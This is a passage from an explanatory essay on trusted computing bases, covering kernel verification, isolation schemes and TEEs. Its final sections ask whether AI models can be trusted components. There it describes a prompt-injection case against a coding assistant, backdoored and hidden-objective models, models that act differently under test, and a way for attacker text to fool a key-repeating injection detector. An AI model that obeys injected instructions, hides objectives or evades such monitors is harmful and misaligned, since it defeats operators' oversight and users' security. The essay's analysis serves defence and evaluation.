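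These figures are not forecasts. Nobody has tested the square rule near this scale, and the calculation treats every line of Linux as being as difficult as a line of seL4, although many are simple hardware definitions. The modular estimate leaves out the work of specifying how the modules interact and proving that they work together. It also assumes that the modules are independent, but Linux's modules depend on one another.

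Linux also has no complete specification. At seL4's ratio of specification to code, someone would have to write about 15 million lines of specification before starting the proof. Palix and colleagues found that only 20% of the lines in Linux 2.6.0 stayed unchanged throughout the 2.6 series, so anyone maintaining a proof would have to revise it constantly.

Heiser concluded in 2018 that verifying Linux was "completely out of the question". That is right if cost grows with the square of code size, but the linear estimate of 34,000 person-years is less discouraging. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, it comes to about $7 billion, less than the tens of billions at which Heiser values the developers' work on Linux. The main obstacle may therefore be how the parts of Linux depend on each other, as in the Multics supervisor, and how fast they change.

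Modularity would probably not have made seL4 itself much easier to verify. Heiser explains that almost everything in it is connected to everything else, because its designers had already moved whatever they could separate out of the kernel. The services outside the kernel are easier to divide. Heiser's group builds a system called LionsOS on seL4, and most of its components have fewer than 500 lines of code. One of its Ethernet drivers has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. But LionsOS is for embedded devices with fixed tasks, so its developers can leave out much of what a general-purpose system needs.

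### What seL4's proofs still assume

seL4's proofs go all the way down to the machine code, which even the Orange Book's highest class did not require, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They still rest on several assumptions and leave some things out:

- **Hardware.** The processor must behave as its specification says. An attacker may be able to make it misbehave, for example by accessing some memory cells so often that neighbouring ones change. The proofs also use a simplified model of the processor, and the 2017 version left out its caches.
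- **Unverified code.** A small amount of assembly language and the code that starts the machine must be correct.
- **Timing.** The proofs don't exclude covert channels that work through timing.
- **Configuration.** The main proofs cover only one processor core. In March 2026 they did not cover seL4's newer mechanism for rationing processor time, and the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was unfinished.
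- **Tools and purpose.** The proof tools must be sound, and the specification must describe what people actually want.

Heiser writes that seL4's proof takes the kernel out of the TCB. In the usual terminology, the kernel is still trusted, and the proof is a very good reason to consider it trustworthy. The TCB also includes the processor, and modern processors are far from small. Even a machine running seL4 therefore has a TCB that nobody has analysed completely, although its software core comes closer to the 1972 requirement than any commercial kernel does.

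### Whether AI has made proofs cheaper

For years, people have used automated provers, which search for a proof by fixed methods, to reduce the work of verification. These provers take little effort to use when they succeed, but they can handle only fairly simple specifications. In April 2025 Heiser thought they had almost no chance of soon verifying anything as complex as seL4. By March 2026 he considered them practical for the small components of LionsOS, because seL4 isolates the components from each other, which lets people verify each one separately.

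Language models can write the same kind of proof that people write for Isabelle, and Isabelle rejects any step that doesn't follow. This makes proof writing an unusually safe task to give to an unreliable system, because its mistakes waste time but won't get a false proof accepted, as long as the checker is sound.

By late 2026 it was still unclear how much AI had reduced the effort of verifying a kernel. In March, Heiser described the work on seL4 as mostly manual, and he expected the proofs for its time mechanism and for LionsOS to be finished in 2027. The 11 person-years spent on seL4 remain the best-documented figure for a proof this difficult, but they reflect what human experts could do in the 2000s and are not a lower limit on the effort such a proof requires.

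Suppose AI cut the effort needed for proofs by a factor of 100. If effort grows with the square of size, the effort that once verified 8,500 lines would verify only 85,000. If it grows in proportion to size, the same effort would verify 850,000, which is close to the size of the web server's kernel. People could analyse more trusted code, but the reduction would still help far more if designers kept the trusted part small and divided it into independent modules.

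Someone would also have to check that the specification is the right one. A model can draft it, but no person could read all 15 million lines. Klein and colleagues suggest proving short, general properties of a long specification, as they did with integrity and confidentiality for seL4. People then need to read and agree on only those properties, but anything the properties leave out remains unchecked.

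## Adding a smaller trusted core to a commercial system

Nobody is close to proving Linux correct, and few customers would give it up for a small kernel that doesn't run their software. Engineers have therefore tried to keep the large operating system but stop trusting it with a few chosen secrets or functions. Because a TCB depends on the security policy, the same computer can have a small TCB for keeping one signing key secret and an enormous one for everything else.

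### Splitting an application

An e-mail program that signs messages needs the user's private key. On an ordinary Linux machine, a flaw in the program or the kernel can expose that key. In *Reducing TCB complexity for security-sensitive applications* (2006), Lenin Singaravelu and colleagues moved only the sensitive part of such a program into a separate trusted process, which they called an AppCore. The AppCore runs on a microkernel, alongside an untrusted copy of Linux that runs the rest of the e-mail program.

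TU Dresden's *Security Architectures* shows this arrangement for the mail program Thunderbird. Signing a message works roughly like this:

1. The user writes a message in Thunderbird and asks to sign it. Thunderbird hands the text to what appears to be the usual signing program.
2. That program is only a proxy, which forwards the text out of Linux to the isolated signing component.
3. The component displays the text in its own window and asks for the passphrase that unlocks the key. A small trusted window system controls the screen and keyboard, so Linux cannot read what the user types there.
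4. If the user agrees, the component signs the text and returns the signature.
5. Thunderbird sends the signed message through Linux's network software.

Linux never holds the key or the passphrase, and the signature reveals any later change to the message. Linux could still submit a different message for signing, so the component has to show the user what it is about to sign. Linux can also read the message or block it, so the split doesn't protect the mail's secrecy or guarantee its delivery.

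In *End-to-End Security of Information Flow in Web-Based Applications*, Singaravelu (2007) has the programmer identify the sensitive data, trace which parts of the program handle it, and move those parts into the AppCore. Data may leave the AppCore only after an operation that makes it safe to release, such as encrypting it or reducing a password check to a yes or no. The programmer can also replace a large component with a minimal one. For a shopping client, a minimal encryption library was less than a hundredth of the size of the one in the Mozilla browser.

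The 2006 work split three applications: a shopping client, a gateway for private networks, and e-mail signing. The originals had a few hundred thousand lines of application code running on millions of lines of system software. The AppCores had tens of thousands of lines, running on about 100,000 lines of system software. The researchers measured the split versions as a few percent slower.

This was a large reduction, but the new TCB was still more than ten times the size of seL4. At the optimistic density of 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines, it would contain more than 50 faults. The method also requires people to find every part of the program that handles the secret. If they miss one, Linux can still access the secret.

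### Flicker and its 250 lines

*Flicker* (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008) does without the microkernel too. It pauses the operating system, runs a small piece of code by itself, and then resumes the operating system. It relies on a special instruction in AMD processors, which has an Intel equivalent, and on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many computers.

One of their examples is a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites by signing certificates. Its signing key is valuable because anyone who steals it can impersonate other people's sites. With Flicker, the authority's computer would use the key as follows:

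1. A Linux module puts the signing code into a block of memory of at most 64 kilobytes and saves the operating system's state.
2. The special instruction stops devices from accessing the block, turns off interrupts and debugging, and sends the block's contents to the TPM.
3. The TPM clears a register and stores a hash of the code there. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. Linux cannot clear this register without running the special instruction again.
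4. The signing code asks the TPM to decrypt the key. The TPM does so only if the register contains the expected fingerprint.
5. The code signs the certificate, erases the key from memory, and returns control to Linux.

Nobody has to trust the Linux module. If it substitutes different code, the fingerprint changes and the TPM won't release the key.

The TPM can also sign a report of the register's contents, which lets another computer check which code ran and what its inputs and outputs were. This is called remote attestation. McCune and colleagues proposed using it to protect website passwords. The isolated code decrypts the visitor's password, checks it and outputs only "match" or "failure", so a compromised operating system never gets the password.

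Every Flicker application relies on about 250 lines of trusted code from Flicker itself, plus the trusted code that programmers add for the application. For a certificate authority, the added code includes the cryptographic routines for signing. The total can still be far smaller than with a hypervisor (also called a virtual machine monitor). McCune and colleagues estimated that Xen, a widely used hypervisor, would add almost 50,000 lines, and that the Linux system managing it could add millions more.

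McCune and colleagues acknowledged that Flicker had high overhead on the hardware of the time, but thought that hardware changes could reduce it by a factor of up to a million. The rest of the computer also has to wait during a session. That is acceptable for signing an occasional certificate, but not for a service that handles secrets continuously.

### Taking Xen's management system apart

A hypervisor can protect a secret continuously, but its management software may be much larger than the hypervisor. In Xen, a privileged virtual machine called Dom0 creates all the others, so it needs access to their memory. Dom0 normally runs a complete copy of Linux with many administration programs. A flaw in any privileged program there could expose every customer's data.

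In 2008, researchers moved the code that builds virtual machines out of Dom0 and into a minimal virtual machine of its own. As a result, Dom0's administration programs no longer needed access to other virtual machines' memory. The builder runs only when a virtual machine starts, so separating it should have little effect on speed afterwards.

However, Dom0's Linux kernel still controlled the hardware. On a computer that does not restrict which memory its devices can access, the kernel could use a disk or network adapter to read other virtual machines' data. It could also stop their disks and networks from working. The new design therefore removed a good deal of code from the TCB for secrecy but much less from the TCB for availability.

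### What Windows, Android and Apple devices isolate

Microsoft, Google and Apple have put similar divisions into everyday products. Microsoft calls its version in Windows virtualization-based security. The Hyper-V hypervisor divides the machine into two levels. The ordinary Windows kernel, its drivers and all the applications run at the lower level, while a separate secure kernel and a few isolated processes run at the higher one.

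One of these processes, part of a feature called Credential Guard, holds the password hashes and login tickets that a PC uses on a company network. An attacker who takes over the ordinary kernel therefore cannot simply copy them and log in from another computer. In 2022 Microsoft began turning Credential Guard on by default for business PCs that meet its requirements.

The hypervisor can also stop the ordinary kernel from running code that hasn't passed a signature check. This makes some attacks on the kernel harder, but a flawed driver still runs if it is signed. In game benchmarks published in 2023, turning on virtualization-based security reduced speed by around 5% on average.

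The TCB for these credentials includes the hypervisor, the secure kernel, the isolated process, the firmware and the processor. Outsiders can't count its lines of code without Microsoft's source. In 2024, Alon Leviev of the security company SafeBreach showed that the update system was also part of this TCB. An attacker with administrator rights could use Windows Update to restore old versions of the hypervisor and secure kernel that had known flaws.

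Android's equivalent is the protected Kernel-based Virtual Machine (pKVM), a small hypervisor that starts as part of Linux and then takes control of memory away from the main Linux kernel. An application can put sensitive work, such as running an AI model on personal data, into a protected virtual machine whose memory the main kernel can't read. The main kernel still schedules the virtual machine's processor time, so it can stop the work.

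Google announced in August 2025 that pKVM had received a certificate at level 5 of SESIP, a scheme for evaluating the security of connected devices. Level 5 is the highest, and it requires a laboratory to test the product against highly skilled attackers. An independent evaluation is better evidence than the maker's own tests, but it doesn't prove that the code is correct. The certificate also covers only the version and configuration that the laboratory evaluated, and phone makers add their own firmware and sometimes their own extensions to pKVM.

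Apple calls its isolated components exclaves. They run outside the main kernel of recent iPhones and Macs and, among other things, control the indicator that shows when the camera or microphone is on. An attacker who takes over the main kernel should therefore be unable to record someone without the indicator appearing.

Apple has published little about the design of exclaves, but independent researchers have worked out much of it from the published parts of Apple's kernel and the compiled software on its devices. They found that a separate monitor controls which memory the main kernel can use, so exclaves depend on that monitor as well as on their own kernel. Analyses published in 2025 described the move to exclaves as a step towards a microkernel. Without the source code, nobody outside Apple can count the lines of trusted code or check them all.

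### Trusted execution environments

A company that rents a computer in a data centre may want to keep its data secret from the data centre's owner, who controls the hypervisor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates even from the operating system and hypervisor. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how current versions work:

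- The processor encrypts the protected program's data before sending it to the memory chips. The hypervisor can still move the data around, but sees only the encrypted form.
- When the program starts, the processor records a hash of it.
- The processor signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
- The customer's computer checks the report before sending any secrets.

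How much software this leaves in the TCB depends on the type of TEE. Intel's older SGX protects a single process, so the customer doesn't have to trust any operating system with the program's secrets. The newer confidential virtual machines from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, which makes them much easier to use with existing software. But if the customer runs an ordinary copy of Linux inside, a flaw in that kernel can expose everything the TEE is meant to protect. Gloria Z recommends a minimal system image, although AI programs typically still need a kernel to run the graphics processor's driver.

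A valid report shows which program started, but someone still has to examine that program to determine whether it is safe. The hash may also leave out settings that change what the program does. The security company Trail of Bits found this to be an important source of flaws when it audited WhatsApp's system for private AI processing.

All these environments depend on the processor, which is complicated and has its own firmware. Programs on the same machine share parts of the processor, and researchers have repeatedly used the traces one program leaves there to extract another program's secrets. Manufacturers have corrected many of these flaws through updates, but removing some of the features responsible would slow the processor down.

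In 2025 several research groups published physical attacks on TEEs in current Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs access to the machine and connects inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. In some of the attacks, researchers obtained the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. Both manufacturers consider such attacks outside what these products are meant to protect against.

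McCune and colleagues had likewise excluded attackers who monitor the connection between processor and memory, because they considered such attacks too sophisticated. Even if their 250 lines had no bugs, the security of the signing key would still depend on that assumption. The assumption is more reasonable for a company's own locked server room than for a data centre whose owner is the suspected attacker.

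Customers can't easily check the hardware themselves, so they have to trust the manufacturer to design and build the chip correctly and keep its certification keys safe. Several projects publish open designs for security chips, and some commercial products already use them. But anyone who receives a finished chip still has few ways to check that it matches the published design.

### Asterinas: a small trusted part inside the kernel

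Engineers can also write a new kernel that runs Linux's applications, instead of putting a small core under Linux. *Asterinas* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes one written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects most of the memory errors common in C. These include writing past the end of a block of memory, the mistake in the sound-card driver. The paper cites an estimate that memory errors cause 60 to 70% of the security flaws in system software written in C.

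A kernel must do some things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware directly. Rust allows these only in sections the programmer marks "unsafe". Other Rust kernels have such sections in many components, including the drivers, but Asterinas confines them to one framework. Its file systems, network code and drivers use the framework's functions and contain no unsafe code.

Everything still runs in kernel mode, so a request from one part of the kernel to another is an ordinary function call. The compiler provides the separation that a microkernel gets from the hardware. The Rust compiler and its core libraries are therefore in the TCB, although Peng and colleagues don't include them in their line counts:

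| Kernel | Lines in total | Trusted for memory safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterinas | 75,285 | 10,571 | 14.0% |
| Tock | 6,628 | 2,903 | 43.8% |
| Theseus | 70,468 | 43,978 | 62.4% |
| RedLeaf | 25,992 | 17,182 | 66.1% |

These figures count only lines that produce code in the finished kernel, so they are lower than ordinary source counts. Over three years, the trusted framework grew more slowly than the rest of Asterinas.

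The trusted part is small only if the policy is memory safety. If a programmer writes a file system in safe Rust but makes it check the wrong user's permissions, the compiler still accepts the program, which then lets one user read another's files. If the policy is to keep users' files secret, any part of the kernel that makes or carries out access decisions is still in the TCB, however safely it handles memory.

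Peng and colleagues tested the memory-management part of the framework with a tool that checks for violations of Rust's rules. The tests ran all of that part's unsafe sections and about 93% of its lines. They found several errors, which the developers fixed, but the tests don't establish that the framework is sound.

The developers also compared the speed of Asterinas with that of Linux 5.15 on one processor core. Asterinas handled 17% more work than Linux with the web server Nginx and 31% more with the database Redis, but 15% less with SQLite, another database. These results probably overstate Asterinas's speed somewhat. It did well partly because its network code lacks congestion control, which slows down senders when a network is overloaded. To make the comparison fairer, the developers turned off some Linux features that Asterinas lacked, including protections against processor flaws.

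Asterinas supports more than 210 of Linux's system calls, the requests that applications make to the kernel. That is enough for these applications but not for everything that runs on Linux. Linux now accepts modules in Rust, which gives some of the benefit without a new kernel. However, Heiser points out that Rust can protect the rest of the kernel from a faulty module but not the module from the rest of the kernel.

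### LionsOS and the choice between new and old drivers

Anyone who replaces a kernel has to find drivers for it. LionsOS, the embedded operating system built on seL4, offers two ways to do this. Developers can write a new driver, which is often short, or run an existing Linux driver inside a virtual machine. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, compared the lengths of Ethernet drivers for three pieces of hardware:

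| Hardware | Linux | LionsOS |
|---|---|---|
| NXP i.MX8, 1 gigabit per second | 4,775 lines | 569 lines |
| Amlogic S905X3, 1 gigabit per second | 10,678 lines | 397 lines |
| Intel X550, 10 gigabits per second | 3,019 lines | 668 lines |

A second-year student wrote the first of the LionsOS drivers less than 18 months after writing her first program. The drivers are short partly because they only translate between the hardware and a standard interface. Separate components share the device among applications and copy data between them. On the Amlogic machine, these components add 361 lines, but the total is still less than a tenth the length of the Linux driver.

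The code for internet protocols is much longer, at about 16,000 lines, but it runs as a library inside each application that needs it. A flaw in this code can harm that application without giving an attacker control of the others.

Even short drivers take time to write, and some manufacturers don't document their hardware well enough for anyone to write one. Developers can instead run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine with a minimal copy of Linux. The hardware restricts which memory the device can access, so the driver can't use the device to attack the rest of the system. Connecting a new class of device takes a few weeks, according to Heiser and colleagues, and the same connection then works for other devices of that class.

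Running Linux drivers in virtual machines takes extra memory. The virtual machine for a storage driver needed 12 megabytes, the one for sound needed 18, and the one for graphics, which the developers hadn't optimised, needed 128. Access to the device is also slower, so this approach doesn't suit the busiest devices. Heiser advises against reusing Linux drivers for safety-critical devices, because whatever depends on the device still depends on Linux.

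The group's payment terminal for shops uses both kinds of driver. Apart from seL4, it has about 3,100 lines of trusted code, plus about 66,000 lines of libraries that can't break the isolation between components. Its graphics driver is a Linux driver in a virtual machine. An attacker who takes over that driver can't read other components' memory, but might be able to show a customer the wrong price. If the policy requires customers to see the correct price, the Linux kernel in that virtual machine is part of the TCB.

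Heiser and colleagues also measured network speed on a small Arm computer with one processor core in use. LionsOS handled a full gigabit per second with about a third of the core's capacity to spare, while Linux reached its limit at about half that speed. LionsOS was faster even though each packet can require 15 switches between processes, compared with two in Linux. Heiser attributes this to LionsOS executing less code. LionsOS was slower than Linux when reading more than five small files from one directory, because it doesn't cache a directory's contents.

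The measurements come from the system's developers, who don't aim to replace Linux on laptops, phones or cloud servers.

### What remains exposed

These projects show that isolating one function is practical, often with a modest loss of speed, but they provide no assurance about the software left outside. An attacker who takes over Windows on a PC with Credential Guard can still read the user's documents, record what the user types, and use the company network while the user is logged in.

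Keeping a key secret also doesn't prevent its misuse. An attacker who controls the certificate authority's operating system can ask the isolated code to sign a certificate for the attacker's website, and so get the certificate without learning the key. To prevent this, the isolated code has to check whether each request is legitimate, for example by comparing the website's name with an approved list. It then needs a trustworthy way to receive and update the list, so the trusted part grows.

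None of this isolation keeps the large system running. When the faulty CrowdStrike file crashed Windows in 2024, login credentials in a separate process stayed secret, but people couldn't use their computers.

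## What can be established about a large neural network as a trusted component

A certificate authority can isolate its signing code and have someone read every line of it. If the authority lets a neural network decide which requests to approve, it can isolate the network just as well, but nobody can read the weights and predict what the network will approve. The authority is trusting the network, whether or not anyone can show it is trustworthy.

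### When the weights belong to the TCB

A model is in the TCB if its misbehaviour could break the security policy. Most disagreement about this concerns agents, AI models that act by repeatedly calling software tools. The model is usually a large language model, a network whose text output can include commands for a web browser, a mail program or a payment service.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of agent security, puts "core model weights" in the TCB, along with the operator's standing instructions to the model, the software that confines its tools, and the store of passwords and keys. But the same passage calls the model an "untrusted code generator" and says that other software must validate its output before running it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model is a central part of the TCB in many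 AI systems, while a growing number of designs treat it as untrusted and enforce the rules elsewhere.

Both positions can be right because they can refer to different policies. In one of Dehghantanha's scenarios, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set up a copy. An attacker has added a line to the project's description that instructs any AI reading it to download and run a certain program. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its data as an instruction. Suppose the assistant can run programs only in a sandbox, which is isolated from the user's private files. If the policy is that downloaded programs must not read those files, the sandbox enforces it whatever the model does, so the model is outside the TCB. If the policy is instead that the finished copy must contain no malicious code, the model can violate it inside the sandbox by following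 the attacker's instruction, so the weights are in the TCB.

One can usually tell whether a model's weights are in the TCB for a policy by supposing that an attacker writes the model's output and asking whether the policy still holds. Dehghantanha comes close to this test by advising operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. An operator who accepts that advice but still has the weights in the TCB for some policy has no assurance that the system will enforce it.

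Some of the disagreement is only about how to define the TCB. Christodorescu and colleagues define it as the part of a system that an attacker cannot influence. A model that reads web pages can't meet that definition, since anyone with a web page can influence it. Their definition describes what a TCB ought to be, whereas the older definition covers whatever the system relies on, including components that attackers can easily influence.

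### A short program and billions of weights

The program that runs a neural network can be very short. For each layer of the network, it multiplies the input by tables of weights and applies a few simple functions. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 700 lines of C that runs Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Commercial services use far longer programs, mostly for speed. People could plausibly prove Karpathy's program correct, but the proof would show only that it does the arithmetic properly. The model's output depends on its weights, and the smallest version of Llama 2 has 7 billion of them.

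An operating system of that size would also be impossible to analyse completely. But someone wrote nearly every line of Linux for a purpose, and a reviewer can ask whether the line achieves it, whereas nobody chose the value of any particular weight in a neural network. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them all in small steps, bringing the network's output closer to what the developers reward.

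A large neural network also does not divide into modules that people could verify one at a time, an approach that would have drastically reduced the work of proving Linux correct. Its layers have no specifications of their own, and a single weight can contribute to answers about chemistry, poetry and passwords. Some recent models activate only a few of their parts, called experts, for each piece of text. This saves computing time, but training determines what each expert does, so the experts have no specifications either.

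The network as a whole lacks a complete specification too. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment "that we're done" on issue 745 in a software project. One can write precise access rules for this task that let the agent open that issue, write in its comment box and access nothing else. The rules have to change if the user asks for a summary of the issue instead. And no precise statement covers the rest of what the user wants, such as a comment that is true, polite and clear to colleagues. seL4's developers could prove their kernel correct because they had a written description of everything it should do.

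Weights and lines of code have little in common, so the model's 7 billion weights don't make it 170 times as large as Linux, which has 41 million lines. Engineers routinely round weights to a quarter of their original precision, and the model usually behaves almost the same, while changing one character in a line of C often breaks the program. The formula for expected faults doesn't apply either, because there is no average number of faults per thousand weights. An undesirable behaviour typically comes from many weights together, none of which is wrong by itself.

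### What formal verification had proved by 2026

Researchers can nevertheless prove some properties of networks, usually local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer. For an image x and a limit ε, a verification tool has to prove that the network gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. This specification is short and exact, but it covers only images close to x.

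A simple way to prove such a property is to calculate the range of values that each number in the network can take, but these ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose that two units both compute max(0, x) for the same x between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one result from the other. The answer is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the range of each result gives a range of −1 to 1. Better tools keep a formula for how each number depends on the input. If that isn't enough, they split the problem into cases, according to whether a particular unit's input is positive or negative. If n units have inputs that could be either, there can be 2^n cases, so the work may grow exponentially.

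Each year a competition compares these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Its results on three groups of problems show how little the number of weights says about difficulty:

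| Network | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Generates a picture of a vehicle at a given distance | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Labels small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The tools have also become much faster. Some of the collision-avoidance problems originally took days, but the best tools now settle each of the 186 within about two minutes.

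The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, the same number as the previous year's largest, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion, nearly 1,300 times as many. The competition includes some transformers, the type of network behind language models, but the two in its main transformer benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify. The two networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

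The competition's closest test to language is a set of 1,080 problems about sentences, such as users' questions to a chatbot about whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network with about 4,000 weights then sorts these lists into two classes, and the tools verify only this small network. The proof covers a box of values around the lists that the researchers obtained by rewording a sentence. It doesn't show that every rewording falls inside the box, and it doesn't cover the language model that produces the lists.

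Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such image classifier that was right on 83.5% of test images. For 66.0% of the images, verification could guarantee that the classifier would still give the correct answer after tiny changes to the image. When the permitted changes were four times as large, a similar network was right on 57.2% of images and had a guarantee for only 35.5%. The competition's winner settled 38 of 60 problems involving networks of this kind, though many of the problems were chosen for their difficulty.

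The verdicts also depend on the tools being correct. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-place tool and one for the winner. The second-place tool had none, although two researchers had produced it in two months by having the AI system Claude write the code. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round numbers, so a proof may not hold for inputs very close to the boundary between two answers. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

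Researchers are trying to extend these methods to large language models. Faster tools will help, but someone would still have to specify which properties to prove. Local robustness makes sense for images, because changing every pixel slightly shouldn't change how a stop sign is classified, but adding the word "not" to a sentence is a small change that should alter the answer.

### Interpretability

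Interpretability research tries to explain how a network produces its output. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or an attempt to deceive. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. This is better evidence than a correlation because it tests whether the feature influences the output.

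A complete explanation of this kind would come close to the analysis that Anderson demanded, but existing explanations are far from complete. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a method for tracing the steps by which one of its models reached an answer. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and understanding the result took a person several hours even for prompts of a few dozen words. Explaining one answer also doesn't establish how the model will respond to a different prompt.

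Interpretability is more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. In another experiment that year, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. Some of the successful teams used interpretability, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. All four teams had also been told that there was a hidden objective. If a team examines an ordinary model and finds nothing, Anderson's objection to hired attackers applies again.

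There are also theoretical reasons to expect that some faults will escape inspection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how the person who trains a model could add a backdoor, a secret way to control its answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody could feasibly find it by testing the model or, for certain simple kinds of network, even by examining all the weights. They did not prove this for large language models, but the result rules out a general method for finding every backdoor in every network.

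Christodorescu and colleagues propose using interpretability to enforce a policy. If researchers could find the part of a model that handles a sensitive operation, they could make the model discard that part's output whenever the policy forbids the operation. Christodorescu and colleagues present this as a long-term research problem because it would need models whose internal workings people can inspect reliably.

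### How far testing can go

The remaining method is to test the model and count its failures. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of completing n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below a limit L, testers need enough failure-free trials that a model with p = L would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. When L is small, this takes about 3/L trials. A limit of one failure in a thousand therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million. If the model fails once during the test, the one-in-a-million limit requires about 4.7 million trials.

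A computer can run 3 million trials of a language model, but the answers also have to be checked for failures. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A second model could check them faster, but if it never detects some type of failure, the trials provide no evidence about failures of that type.

These limits apply to all software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as aircraft controls, where the target may be one failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote. The calculated reliability is excellent if the versions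 fail independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and demonstrating independence would take an infeasible amount of testing. The same objection applies to using several AI models to check one another, especially if they learned from similar data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the limit in another way. Suppose that a program has run for t hours without failing, and that all failure rates were considered equally likely beforehand. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then t/(t + s). A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds on the next thousand and very little confidence about the next million. Justifying more confidence requires other strong evidence from the start. A proof or a complete review can provide it for a small program,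 but there is nothing comparable for a large network.

These calculations assume that the test cases come from the same conditions as real use, an assumption that an attacker deliberately breaks. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a certain sequence of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10^28 such sequences, so 3 million random ones would almost certainly not include it. The attacker who planted the behaviour knows the sequence, so they can trigger the behaviour on the first attempt and repeat it as often as they like.

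Attackers can also search for weaknesses that nobody planted. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although success rates in the original tests had mostly been near zero. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks used in those tests.

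Conditions can also differ without an attacker. Users find new purposes for a model, and each new version needs new trials because retraining may change any of the model's behaviour. Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people.

### A monitor that is right 99% of the time

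Some systems use a model as their reference monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues call the result a probabilistic TCB. They compare it with a feature of modern processors that marks parts of memory as data and prevents anything stored there from being executed. Programmers can build other defences on this feature because it always blocks execution. If it worked only most of the time, an attacker could keep trying until the code ran.

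Suppose that a monitor blocks 99% of forbidden actions. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Better monitors postpone the problem:

| Forbidden actions blocked | At least one success in 100 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | Almost certain |
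| 99.99% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 99.9999% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The 63% illustrates how quickly a small weakness accumulates, but it is not a forecast, because real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker repeats the same request, the monitor will probably give the same answer each time, so 100 attempts are hardly better than one. But if the monitor fails on a whole category of requests, such as those in a rare language, an attacker who discovers this no longer needs 100 attempts.

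One existing detector shows how an attacker can do better than chance. The detector gives a model a suspicious text, a secret key and an instruction to repeat the key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text presumably contained an instruction that the model followed instead, and the detector rejects the text. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the detector was almost perfectly accurate against existing attacks. But the model processes the key and the attacker's text together, so the attacker can write a text that instructs the model to repeat the key and then carry out the attack.

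The monitor can also block harmless actions. If 100 of a million actions are malicious and the monitor misjudges 1% of the malicious actions and 1% of the legitimate ones, it will catch 99 malicious actions and block about 10,000 legitimate ones. Operators who make the monitor more lenient to avoid these interruptions will let more attacks through.

Christodorescu and colleagues call building provable defences on such a TCB "a challenging—perhaps impossible—task", partly because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. This randomness matters less than it seems, because operators can largely turn it off, and a model that always makes the same mistake is no safer. Randomness is also compatible with security. An attacker who guesses a random 128-bit encryption key has one chance in 2^128 of being right, and even a trillion guesses make no practical difference. Encryption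 is dependable because there is good reason to believe that no attacker can do much better than guessing. Nobody has a comparable reason to trust a language model, and Christodorescu and colleagues say it is unclear what the underlying security assumption could be.

### Where statistical evidence may be enough

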